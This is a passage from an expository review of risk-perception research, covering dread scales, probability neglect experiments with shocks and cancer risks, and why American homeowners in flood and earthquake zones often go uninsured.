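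The grouping of the scales also varies. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, the catastrophic, dread and fatality scales formed one dimension, and the two scales for lack of knowledge belonged to another. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, by contrast, lack of control was one of the main components of dread risk.

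The two results do not directly contradict each other. Fox-Glassman and Weber looked for scales that rise and fall together across hazards, while the disease study looked for scales that do so across people. Someone can think COVID-19 is very deadly and also that masks and distance give her good control over it. A researcher who adds up the classic "dread" scales for a new disease may therefore be mixing two separate beliefs.

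### Trust, nature and worldviews

Sjöberg proposes another factor to explain what dread and novelty do not, the belief that a technology tampers with nature. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he argues that adding this "unnatural risk" to the usual factors improves the explanation considerably, and he found that in some data it accounted for much of the influence otherwise attributed to dread. But Willis and colleagues report that four factors, including unnatural risk, explained only 28% of the variance in Sjöberg's study of nuclear waste and 20% in one on a Chernobyl-type accident.

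Trust may also help explain perceived risk, since few people can check a reactor's safety themselves and must rely on those who run and inspect it. Sjöberg says that trust typically explains only about 10% of the variance in perceived risk. A 1999 study by Siegrist found a much stronger relationship, but Sjöberg attributes this to the questionnaire, which measured both trust and risk by asking people to agree or disagree with similar statements. Other studies asked for separate ratings. Sjöberg says that his own later study confirmed his suspicion about the questionnaire.

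The kind of trust also seems to matter. Sjöberg cites interviews in two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. Some residents did not distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the waste. He suggests that they doubted science itself, because even honest and competent experts may not know what buried waste will do. In his later surveys, perceived risk was more closely related to the belief that science does not have all the answers than to distrust of experts or organisations.

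The third candidate is the cultural theory of risk, proposed by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that people fear whatever threatens the kind of society they prefer. If so, egalitarians, who value fairness and distrust concentrated power, would worry about nuclear power and large companies. Hierarchists, who value order, would worry about crime, and individualists, who dislike interference, would worry about restrictions on markets. The theory also describes fatalists, who feel that events are beyond their control.

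Marris and colleagues tested this on the Norwich respondents, and 18 of the 25 predictions they had drawn from the theory proved correct. For example, respondents with more egalitarian views were more concerned about nuclear power, ozone depletion and genetic engineering, while those with more hierarchical views were more concerned about mugging and terrorism. But the correlations were weak, the strongest being 0.34, and worldviews explained at most 14% of the variance in any rating, compared with up to 50% for the nine characteristics.

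Part of the weakness may come from the measurement. Only 14% of respondents scored above the midpoint on just one of the four worldviews, so the questionnaire did not sort people cleanly. The comparison with the nine characteristics is also somewhat unfair to cultural theory. Asking whether nuclear power is deadly, dreaded and harmful to future generations comes close to asking whether it is risky. Questions about equality and authority do not mention the hazard, so even a modest correlation with the answers is more informative about where the disagreement comes from.

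### What rating studies cannot show

All these percentages describe correlations, so "explained" variance does not establish a cause. People may think nuclear power is risky because they dread it, or they may dread it because they think it is risky. An old dislike of it could also raise both ratings. A 1988 experiment by Kraus and Slovic, which Willis and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing a cause. Respondents judged unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven characteristics, and those characteristics explained a median of 69% of the variance in each person's risk ratings. But the respondents had little other information, whereas someone thinking about a real reactor also has memories, loyalties and news reports.

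People's ratings of a risk also depend on whose risk they have in mind. Sjöberg reports that they usually rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, especially when they feel in control, as with smoking. When a question doesn't specify whose risk to rate, they seem to answer for people in general. Yet he finds that demand for government action on technological and environmental risks depends more on how much danger people think they face themselves. Asking people only how risky a technology is may therefore fail to measure their sense of personal risk, the judgment that matters most for policy.

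The researchers also choose what respondents think about. In the first of the two studies by Willis and colleagues, each person made 664 ratings in about an hour to an hour and a half, covering everything from sewage in the ocean to golf courses. Few of them had probably formed an opinion about the ecological effects of golf beforehand. Respondents give every hazard the same few seconds of attention, although outside the laboratory they think a great deal about some hazards and not at all about most. Someone may give nuclear power the highest dread rating without having thought about it for years. To find out which hazards come to mind unprompted, researchers have to ask an open question before they show anyone a list.

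## When do people ignore how likely a harm is?

A high dread rating shows that a hazard frightens people, but not whether they would be less frightened if it were less likely. To find that out, researchers have to vary the probability of a harm while keeping the harm the same. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected experiments of this kind. He argues that when people feel strongly about a bad outcome, they focus on the outcome and give too little thought to its likelihood, a pattern he named probability neglect.

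### Strong and weak neglect

Probability neglect can be strong or weak. In the strong form, probability makes no difference, so people would pay as much to remove a 1% chance of a harm as a 99% chance. In the weak form, they would pay more to remove the larger chance, but far less than 99 times as much. Sunstein claims only the weak form. He writes that large differences in probability often affect people, but that when their emotions are engaged, the effect is far smaller than standard theory predicts.

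Neglecting a probability is different from overestimating it. The opponents of nuclear power who expected a major accident may have overestimated its probability. Sunstein admits that neglect and overestimation are often hard to tell apart in practice. Experimenters try to separate them by telling participants the probability, but participants may not believe the figure.

Weak neglect is common even when nothing in the question is especially frightening. Sunstein describes a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and few people know whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot without another risk to compare it with. But even in a study where people compared two reductions in the risk of a serious injury, they would pay only 20% more for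 a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000. A proportionate payment for the larger reduction would have been three times the payment for the smaller one.

The probability weighting in prospect theory already allows for some insensitivity to probability. To support Sunstein's claim about emotion, an experiment has to show that strong feelings make people even less sensitive. It therefore has to compare responses to an affect-rich outcome, which arouses strong feeling, and an affect-poor one, such as a small loss of money, at the same probabilities.

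### Electric shocks and cash penalties

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people to imagine an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. The chance of the bad outcome was 1% for some people and 99% for others. Everyone said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

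*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that people would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a shock that was certain to happen, so the shock was about as bad in money terms as the cash penalty it was compared with. Avoiding a 1% chance of either should therefore have been worth about 20 cents, and avoiding a 99% chance just under $20. The median payments to avoid the cash penalty were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For the shock, they were $7 and $10, so the payment rose by only 43% when the probability rose 99-fold.

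Dividing each payment by the value of the outcome when it is certain gives a rough decision weight. The cash payments imply weights of 0.05 for a 1% chance and 0.90 for a 99% chance, close to the 0.04 and 0.95 that Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives for losses. The shock payments imply weights of 0.35 and 0.50 for the same chances, far from the formula's values.

People would pay about 35 times the proportionate amount to avoid an unlikely shock, but only half the proportionate amount to avoid an almost certain one. Probability neglect can therefore also make people respond too weakly to a likely harm.

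The median shock payment rose by $3 between a 1% and a 99% chance of a shock, but by almost $10 between 99% and certainty. Participants seem to have distinguished between a possible shock and a certain one while caring little about how likely a possible shock was.

### Arsenic and a gruesome cancer

Sunstein tested a more serious harm, cancer from arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. Some students read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student saw one version and ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more".

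With the plain description, the mean payment rose from $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger one, a factor of 2.7. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, a factor of 1.8. Both increases are far below the tenfold rise in risk. Sunstein calls the difference between the two increases highly suggestive, but it was not statistically significant.

In dollars, the larger risk raised the mean payment by similar amounts, $123 with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. The gruesome wording seems to have added around $50 to the payment at either level of risk, without much changing how students responded to probability. The Chicago study is good evidence that even highly educated people respond weakly to small probabilities, but it gives little support to the idea that emotion is the reason.

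Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the study with 67 Harvard law students in 2008 and got a clearer result. The mean rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description, but only from $212 to $250 with the gruesome one, for which the median fell from $200 to $100. They report that probability had a highly significant effect with the plain description and no detectable effect with the gruesome one.

The answer form may have contributed to this result because its highest option was "$800 or more". Students who read the gruesome description would pay an average of $212 to remove the smaller risk, so a proportionate payment for the larger risk would have been over $2,000. But the median payment for the larger risk was $100, so most students could have given a much higher figure. The small size of the groups is a bigger worry, as the smallest had 13 students.

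### The price of accepting a shock

In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked the same Harvard students how much they would have to be paid to accept a painful but harmless shock. Some were asked about a shock that was certain and others about a 1% chance of one, either straight after class or a year later. A student who asked for less than the researchers were offering would take part and be paid the researchers' price. Students who exaggerated could miss a good offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly, which Rottenstreich and Hsee's procedure had not given its participants.

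The median price for a shock that day was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%. The median price for a shock in a year was $50 for a 1% chance and $100 for certainty. In the published version of the paper, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) write that the price "did not vary" between the two probabilities, which would be strong neglect.

The data don't support a conclusion quite that strong. The groups had only 12 to 23 students, and a few students demanded huge sums, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a doubling in price. Mean prices were about twice as high when the shock was certain. But even with groups this small, a difference close to a hundredfold would probably have shown up. Students may also have wanted some of the money just for agreeing to be wired up, which would be equally unpleasant whatever the chance of a shock.

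The table puts the results on a common scale. Its last two columns show the factor by which the payment rose for each tenfold rise in probability. A proportionate response would be about 10, and 1 would mean no response.

| Harm | Probabilities compared | Median payments | Rise per tenfold increase, medians | Rise per tenfold increase, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | 1% and 99% | $1 and $18 | 4.3 | – |
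| Electric shock, to avoid it | 1% and 99% | $7 and $10 | 1.2 | – |
| Cancer, plain description, Chicago | 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | $25 and $100 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, gruesome description, Chicago | 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | $100 and $100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cancer, plain description, Harvard | 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | $25 and $100 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Cancer, gruesome description, Harvard | 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | $200 and $100 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
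| Electric shock today, to accept it | 1% and 100% | $50 and $50 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Electric shock in a year, to accept it | 1% and 100% | $50 and $100 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Even the values for affect-poor outcomes fall well short of 10. The medians for the cancer studies look artificially neat because students could choose only from a few round amounts.

### Why feelings might ignore the odds

To explain this, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people's choices about risk depend partly on what they feel at the moment of decision, and that these feelings often differ from their own assessment of the risk. Nearly all theories of risky choice, they noted, assume instead that people judge how good and how likely each outcome is and then combine the two.

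On this explanation, someone who thinks about the shock pictures the jolt, and the picture is the same whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so her fear is much the same too. If that fear determines what she will pay to avoid it, the payment will hardly change with the probability.

Some direct evidence for the first step comes from experiments Sunstein describes, in which people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more when the shock they expected was stronger, but not when it was more likely. In a similar experiment from 1975, people's heart rates were the same before a 50% chance of a shock as before a certain one, though the certain shock was only twice as likely.

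The second step is less certain. In another study that Sunstein describes, people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they felt about them. Their worry hardly depended on the probability of a loss, but the amount they would pay did. People's decisions can therefore depend on the odds even when their worry barely does, at least when the outcome is money.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein also expected that students facing a year's wait for the shock would be more anxious and so name a higher price, but they found no reliable increase. They suggest that people may not think much about how anxious they will be later. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that anxiety sets the price.

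People offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, including terrorism. This finding fits the idea that a vivid picture drives what people will pay, since the word "terrorism" brings a scene to mind and "all causes" does not.

Mental images of the outcome can't fully explain why people ignore probability. Sandman and colleagues compared people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. People responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1 million risk, but their responses to radon varied with the probability. Even when the risk and the harm were identical, they saw nuclear waste as more threatening and were more inclined to act against it. The researchers attributed this to outrage at a risk that someone else had created.

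Sandman and colleagues found that outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. This is partly because the difference in risk had so little effect. When people barely respond to probability, even moderate anger can affect them as much as a very large change in it.

### What is 1% of a shock?

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offered an explanation that does not depend on emotion. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but a shock has no familiar price to multiply by its probability. They may respond weakly to the odds of a shock simply because they don't know how to combine those odds with how bad the shock would be.

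They had some evidence for this. In one of their experiments, people who put a money value on an item before valuing a gamble for it were as sensitive to probability as people gambling for money. But the items were ordinary consumer goods, which arouse little feeling, so the experiment could not show whether pricing something frightening would have the same effect.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students at the University of Basel how much more they would pay for a drug to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then made 13 choices between two drugs, each with some chance of causing a side effect. They also made the same 13 choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they had said they would pay to avoid it.

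Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She must choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the insomnia drug is slightly better by her own valuation. If she ignores the probabilities and just avoids the worse side effect, she will choose the fever drug instead. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is called the minimax rule.

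The students reversed their choice from one version to the other 46% of the time. Random choice would produce a similar rate, but with about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Where expected value and minimax recommended different options, 86% of the reversals followed expected value for money and minimax for side effects.

Pachur and colleagues then worked out which rule best described each student's choices. Minimax best described 5% of the students when they chose between money losses and 45% when they chose between side effects. In a second study, 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel extras, such as a sea view or a massage. 39% went for the best prize regardless of its probability, compared with 4% when the prizes were money. People can therefore ignore probability when the outcomes are pleasant too.

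### Do people stop looking at the probabilities?

A third study tracked what information 96 students looked at. Outcomes and probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and students had to click on a box to see its contents. For money losses, they looked up outcomes 5.6 times per choice and probabilities 5.5 times, compared with 4.5 and 4.0 times for side effects.

The students paid slightly less attention to probabilities when side effects were involved. Probabilities fell from 50% to 47% of everything they looked up. Even the students whose choices fitted minimax looked up probabilities more than four times per choice, so if they neglected probabilities, they did so mostly when weighing what they had seen.

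Minimax may also fit some people who use probabilities. Pachur and colleagues sorted students mainly between minimax and strict expected value, so a student who gave the probabilities some weight, but less than proportionate weight, might have ended up in the minimax group. When the researchers pooled the choices about side effects, minimax and prospect theory fitted them about equally well. Prospect theory fitted the choices about hotel extras better.

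Suter, Pachur and Hertwig tested this with 82 Basel students in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (2015). Each student made 44 choices of each kind, with probabilities from 0.3% to 98%, enough to fit prospect theory to each student separately. Half the students also saw their own price beside each side effect, for instance "fever (15 francs)".

Among the students who did not see prices, 95% fitted prospect theory when they chose between money losses, and none fitted minimax. When they chose between side effects, 31% fitted minimax, 29% fitted prospect theory and 40% fitted neither. So strong neglect describes some people's choices between side effects, but probably not most people's. The students who fitted neither may have chosen inconsistently or followed a rule that the researchers did not test.

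Showing students the prices did not detectably increase how often they chose the option with the better expected value. Even the most favourable estimate within the margin of error would close less than a third of the gap between side effects and money. The lack of a familiar price may explain how people value consumer goods, but it does not seem to explain most of the gap for side effects.

Suter and colleagues also compared more and less upsetting outcomes of the same kind. They measured sensitivity to probability on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For money losses, it was 0.42 for mildly upsetting losses and 0.23 for more upsetting ones. For side effects, the figures were 0.29 and 0.22. The objection about prices can't explain the difference among money losses, since every money loss has a price. The size of the losses might explain it, because the median loss was 200 francs in the more upsetting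 group and 15 in the other.

### Choices between real shocks

The Basel students made only hypothetical choices. If fear makes people ignore probability, real pain should make them ignore it even more. Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people in Atlanta electric shocks to the foot while they were in a brain scanner. The researchers found the strongest shock each person could bear, then used a range of weaker ones. After 120 practice rounds, each person made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one.

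Berns and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to these choices. The median value of the parameter that measures distortion was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for imaginary losses of money. At that value, raising the probability of a shock from 1/6 to 5/6 roughly triples the weight people give it, whereas a proportionate response would be five times as large. People facing real shocks were somewhat insensitive to probability, but no more so than people facing imaginary losses.

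The method may have made people look more sensitive to probability than they were. The formula needed a complete ranking of 20 gambles, which make 190 pairs, but people had made choices for only 60 of those pairs. For the rest, the researchers assumed that people would never prefer a shock that was stronger and at least as likely, or more likely and at least as strong. This assumption is reasonable, but it builds some response to probability into the ranking.

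The choices themselves are also evidence against strong neglect. In six cases, the researchers offered the same two shocks again with both probabilities doubled. Someone who ignored probability and always took the weaker shock would never switch, but at least 25 of the 37 people switched at least once, though some of them may have done so out of carelessness.

This study does not directly conflict with Rottenstreich and Hsee's, because the lowest probability in Atlanta was 1/6, while the most striking result in the earlier study was that people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. The people in Atlanta also saw both options side by side as pie charts and had already felt the shocks many times. Experience may have made the shocks less frightening, or the charts may have made the odds easier to use.

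### From harmless shocks to catastrophes

Together, the experiments are good evidence for weak neglect and for the claim that affect-rich outcomes usually make it worse. Strong neglect appears in some medians from small groups and in the choices of a minority of students. But most of these studies concern small harms, such as a harmless shock or a week of fever, and most participants were students. The arsenic studies combined a deadly harm with the very small probabilities typical of catastrophes, but their groups were small and their answer form was coarse.

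The student samples may make probability neglect look weaker than it is. Sunstein notes that his Chicago law students, whom he describes as relatively sophisticated, were far more sensitive to probability than the people in Kunreuther's studies. People with less practice in using numbers might respond to probability even less than the students did.

People may consider the odds more carefully when they actually have to pay or wait for a precaution than when the payment is imaginary. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers would pay less, and spend less time in security queues, than other people would to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. They would have to pay and queue on every trip, so they had more reason to ask whether the precaution was worth it.

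Prices in real markets also reflect differences in risk. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more, and car prices vary with the probability of serious injury in an accident. Sunstein suggests that this can happen even if most people ignore small differences in probability, because the few who notice them are enough to move prices. The market as a whole would then be more responsive to risk than a typical buyer, so its prices can't be used to infer how much each household considers the odds.

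## Why do so many households in flood and earthquake zones go uninsured?

In the experiments with electric shocks, people would pay about 35 times the expected loss to avoid a 1% chance of harm. Many American homeowners do the opposite with floods and earthquakes. Some face a 1% chance each year of losing most of their wealth, yet go without insurance even when a subsidy makes it cheaper than the expected loss. Standard home insurance usually covers neither floods nor earthquakes, so owners must buy that coverage separately.

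### How many households have cover

FEMA, the US disaster agency, says 4% of all US homeowners have flood insurance, according to Michigan Public's *Flood risk is widespread in the U.S* (2025). That figure includes many homes that are unlikely to flood. The Congressional Budget Office looked only at the roughly 9% of US properties with at least a 1% chance each year of a flood a foot deep or more. MortgagePoint's *Examining the State of Flood Insurance* (2024) reports that in May 2023 about 92% of these had no policy from the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal programme that sells most US flood insurance. Private insurers have only about 12% of the market, so counting their policies would not change that share much.

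FEMA's maps mark flood zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Owners in these zones must have flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, but some have no mortgage and others don't comply. *Though risk increases, flood insurance purchases lag* (Neal, 2023) puts uptake among flood-zone residents at 31%. *Closing the Flood Insurance Gap* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives similar figures for counties recently hit by disasters, and the table shows their average uptake of federal flood insurance.

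| Disaster | Whole county | Inside flood zones |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina floods, 2015 | 5% | 30% |
| Louisiana floods, 2016 | 17% | 31% |
| Hurricane Harvey, Texas, 2017 | 10% | 21% |
| Hurricane Irma, Florida, 2017 | 12% | 31% |
| Hurricanes Irma and Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Only about 20% of the households that Hurricane Sandy flooded in New York City in 2012 had flood insurance, according to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021). *Flood Risk and Flood Insurance* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, estimates that floods did nearly $144 billion of direct property damage in the United States between 2010 and 2023. The federal flood insurance programme paid for about 35% of it. The number of policies fell by about 16% between 2009 and 2023.

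Earthquake cover is just as uncommon in California, which has about two-thirds of the country's earthquake risk. The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* shows that in 2025 about 15.2% of homeowners' policies came with earthquake cover. For all residential policies, including those of renters and landlords, the share was 12.5%.

### Interviews with 3,000 homeowners

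The first large study of why people don't buy flood and earthquake insurance began in 1973. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) describes the study's face-to-face interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. About half had insurance, so the researchers could compare insured and uninsured owners, but the sample doesn't show how common insurance was.

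The interviews took place in 1974, two years after Tropical Storm Agnes and three years after the San Fernando earthquake, so most uninsured owners knew they could buy cover. Lenders had forced relatively few of the insured owners to buy it. The government heavily subsidised flood premiums on existing homes, which made price less of an obstacle.

Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) report in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* that many owners knew nothing about the terms of the insurance or misunderstood them, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would cause. Others had firm estimates of both the premium and their likely losses but often made decisions that contradicted expected utility theory, so ignorance alone could not explain the owners' behaviour.

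Owners said they preferred not to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic think this is understandable, because people have limited time and attention and could not live normally if they worried about every remote danger. Many owners also saw insurance as an investment and felt that premiums were wasted if they never made a claim.

Arrow, whose 1963 article explained why a cautious household should insure against ruin, wrote the foreword to the 1978 book. He was surprised that flood insurance had sold so badly, even though he had never thought markets worked perfectly. He accepted that people should pay less attention to less likely events, but thought their sensitivity "goes down too rapidly as probability decreases".

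He had noticed the same thing when he bought health insurance. His policy paid at most $15,000 a year, and he would happily have paid several times the fair price for cover against larger bills. But few other buyers seemed interested. Many even bought extra policies for the small bills their main policy didn't pay.

### Insuring the likelier, smaller loss

Interviews can't easily separate the effect of probability from those of income, price and past floods. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) therefore used laboratory studies that presented risks as draws from an urn, with a stated chance of losing a stated amount. People bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

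Expected utility theory predicts the reverse when the expected loss is the same. The household in the earlier flood example would pay up to $2,756 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $200,000. If it instead faced a 50% chance of losing $4,000, its expected loss would still be $2,000, but it would pay only about $2,004 for insurance. The smaller loss would hardly affect how it lived, so it would have little reason to pay extra to avoid the uncertainty.

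In most of these experiments, participants had no real money at stake. The researchers also ran a five-hour computer game in which people managed a farm, choosing crops, fertilisers and which natural hazards to insure against. Their pay depended on their results, and they too tended to insure against the smaller, more likely losses.

Slovic and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing $200,000 would then feel less than 50 times as bad as losing $4,000, and people would rather risk the large loss than pay a fair price to insure against it. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below a certain threshold.

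### The threshold model

If p is how likely someone thinks a loss is and p* is their threshold of concern, the threshold model gives this rule:

- If p is no higher than p*, treat the chance of loss as zero and buy no insurance.
- If p is higher than p*, compare the benefit of insurance with its price.

Suppose the household with the $200,000 house has a threshold of 2%. Its chance of flood is 1% a year, so full cover is worth $2,000 a year on average. A subsidy brings the price down to $1,500, which makes insurance a bargain even for someone who doesn't mind risk. But because 1% is below its threshold, the household treats the chance as zero and refuses. It would also refuse at $150. If a flood in the next street then convinced the household that the chance was 3%, it would expect to lose $6,000 a year on average and would readily pay $1,500.

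Under this model, even large changes in perceived risk have no effect below the threshold, but a small rise that crosses it can turn a household that would pay nothing for insurance into one that would pay thousands. The standard probability-weighting formula has no such jump, and it overweights a 1% chance of loss, which should make the household keen to insure.

One reason to ignore risks below a threshold is that finding out about insurance takes time. The household with a 1% flood risk would pay up to $2,756 a year for insurance, so a $2,500 policy would leave it the equivalent of $256 a year better off. That probably justifies a morning spent comparing policies. With a 0.1% risk, it would pay at most $276, so a $250 policy would leave it only $26 better off, and ignoring the risk might be sensible. But with a 2% threshold, the household would ignore the 1% risk too, and give up $256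 a year, or much more at the subsidised price.

### Tests of the threshold model

Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested the model in an online experiment with 1,041 Dutch homeowners, published in 2018. Participants imagined owning a €240,000 house at risk of a flood that would do €60,000 of damage. They considered nine flood probabilities, rising from 1 in 10,000, and for each one gave the most they would pay for full cover or said they would go uninsured. The researchers defined a person's threshold as the probability at which they first offered any money.

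The researchers excluded 59 people who refused every time. Of the other 982, 79.7% offered something even at 1 in 10,000, so their thresholds were lower than that. If the 59 are included, about a quarter of participants would pay nothing at 1 in 10,000. These results suggest that high thresholds are not typical, although some people may have them.

However, an offer of money is weak evidence that someone would buy insurance. When the chance of a flood was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss was €6, but participants could offer as little as €1. The form also listed sixteen amounts to pay but only one option for refusing. Nearly half the participants offered more to insure against a less likely flood than a more likely one at least once, so many may not have considered their answers carefully.

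People who worried more about flooding at their own home had lower thresholds, as did people who expected to regret having no insurance if a flood came. Education and income made no difference to the threshold, though people with more education or higher incomes had a higher maximum payment. Worry and expected regret explained only a small part of the differences between people. The questions about these feelings came after the insurance questions, so some people may have described feelings that fitted the answers they had just given.

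*Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk* (2019) uses the same two emotions and the threshold of concern to study why homeowners neglect flood risk and how much they will pay for insurance.

Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, gave 96 students in Jena, Germany, a chance to earn between 200 and 500 units of an experimental currency. The students then faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of their earnings. Half of the students could buy full insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. When the chance of loss was 1%, 79% of those students bought it, whether they could lose everything or half. When the chance was 0.5%, 71% bought it if they could lose everything and 63% if they could lose half. If these students had a threshold below which they ignored a risk, it was therefore under 0.5% for most of them.

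The other 48 students named the highest price they would pay. On average, they offered 136 units to remove a 1% chance of losing everything and 131 to remove a 0.5% chance, although the expected losses were no more than 5 and 2.5 units. Probability affected whether students bought insurance but hardly affected how much they offered. The high offers may be partly due to the procedure, in which a computer drew the price at random between zero and everything the student had earned.

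Ozdemir and Morone also asked all the students for the lowest probability at which they would buy insurance. The averages ranged from 3.7% to 9%, far above the probabilities at which most of the first group had just bought it. Ozdemir and Morone considered these answers too high to interpret, and concluded that most people were cautious but had no specific threshold. People may be unable to report the threshold they use, so their purchases are better evidence.

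Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) challenged the urn experiments most directly. They held the expected loss constant and found that people bought more insurance at lower probabilities. Real payments may partly explain the different result. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (Robinson, Botzen and Zhou, 2021) cites their study as evidence that people make fewer odd insurance choices when real money is at stake. But payments can't be the whole explanation, because the farm game also paid people according to their results. Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna, also got results that differed from those of the urn experiments when he studied different ways of stating the probability.

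If low probability alone does not put people off insurance in the laboratory, something else must keep them from buying it at home. One difference is that experimenters tell people the probability and ask for a decision on the spot, whereas a homeowner has to think of flooding, find out how likely it is and look for a policy. She may never get that far if she ignores risks below some threshold of probability. An experiment that begins by asking about flood insurance cannot detect this.

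### Price and lack of cash

People may also go uninsured because cover costs too much. Netusil, Kousky and colleagues (2021), in *The Willingness to Pay for Flood Insurance*, surveyed residents of two low- to middle-income neighbourhoods in Portland, Oregon. Those in the flood zone would pay only 47% to 59% of the median premium. The amount they would pay rose with both the actual risk and the risk they perceived, so they were taking the odds into account.

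In real markets, however, price seems to have a fairly small effect. Petkov and Ortega (2024) report an estimate by Bradt and colleagues that a 10% price increase reduces uptake by about 3% (*Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*). If the same relationship held for large changes, halving the price would raise uptake by only about 23%, for instance from 30% to 37% of households.

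Rising prices can account for much of the recent fall in uptake. The average cost of a flood policy for a single-family house rose by 82% between 2009 and 2023, according to Liberty Street Economics. The number of policies fell by about 16%, which is the drop expected from a price increase of that size. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the increase was smaller after adjusting for inflation.

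Some recent premium increases have been much larger. In Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, owners face premiums of over $5,400 a year, an average rise of more than 500%. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* reports a December 2025 study in which such increases substantially reduced insurance uptake, with the steepest drops in lower-income communities.

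Many households could not easily pay even a fair premium. Netusil and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve survey in which about 44% of Americans did not have $400 for an emergency. They also report estimates from Georgia and from nine coastal counties that a 10% higher income is associated with 4% to 5% more flood insurance. In the Dutch experiment, richer homeowners offered to pay more but were no more likely to take a very small risk seriously, which suggests that money mainly limits how much people can pay.

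For earthquakes, price may be the strongest explanation. California homeowners with earthquake cover paid an average of $1,440 for it in 2025, when an ordinary homeowners' policy cost $2,340. The average rate was $1.62 per $1,000 of cover. That rate is fair only if the expected payout each year is 0.16% of the insured amount, equivalent to the total loss of the house about once in 600 years.

Earthquake policies also have high deductibles, so owners must pay for much of the damage themselves. After a 2014 earthquake in La Habra, insurers turned down some claims because the damage was less than the deductible (Insurance Journal, 2014). An owner of a sturdy wooden house some distance from a fault might reasonably decide that such a policy is not worth the money.

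### Expecting the government to pay

Households might also skip insurance because they expect the government to compensate them, an effect economists call charity hazard. This effect is hard to measure with real data, because frequently flooded places tend to have both more insurance and more disaster aid. Robinson and colleagues describe an early study that found more flood insurance where the government had spent more on relief, the opposite of what charity hazard predicts.

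In 2018, Kousky and co-authors separated the effect of aid from that of flood risk by studying the extra aid that politically important states receive in presidential election years. This extra aid is unrelated to flood risk, and in their analysis grants to individuals reduced demand for insurance. A survey of coastal residents at first showed more insurance among people who expected aid, but when researchers reanalysed it with a similar method, expecting aid was associated with less insurance.

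Robinson and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 200 students in Amsterdam. Students wanted less flood insurance when government compensation was certain or when they knew the odds of getting it, but not when the odds were unknown.

Aid in the United States is closer to this last case. Between 2005 and 2014, the government authorised grants to households in only 35% of major disaster declarations, according to Netusil and colleagues. The grants are also small. The Congressional Research Service reports that they averaged $3,014 from 2016 to 2023, compared with $57,410 for a federal flood insurance payment.

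In the 1974 interviews, Kunreuther and Slovic were surprised by how many uninsured owners expected no federal aid at all, even after a major disaster. Expected aid can't explain why those owners had no insurance. Other uninsured owners might expect more help than they would get, and expected aid probably does lower uptake somewhat.

### Flood maps and distrust

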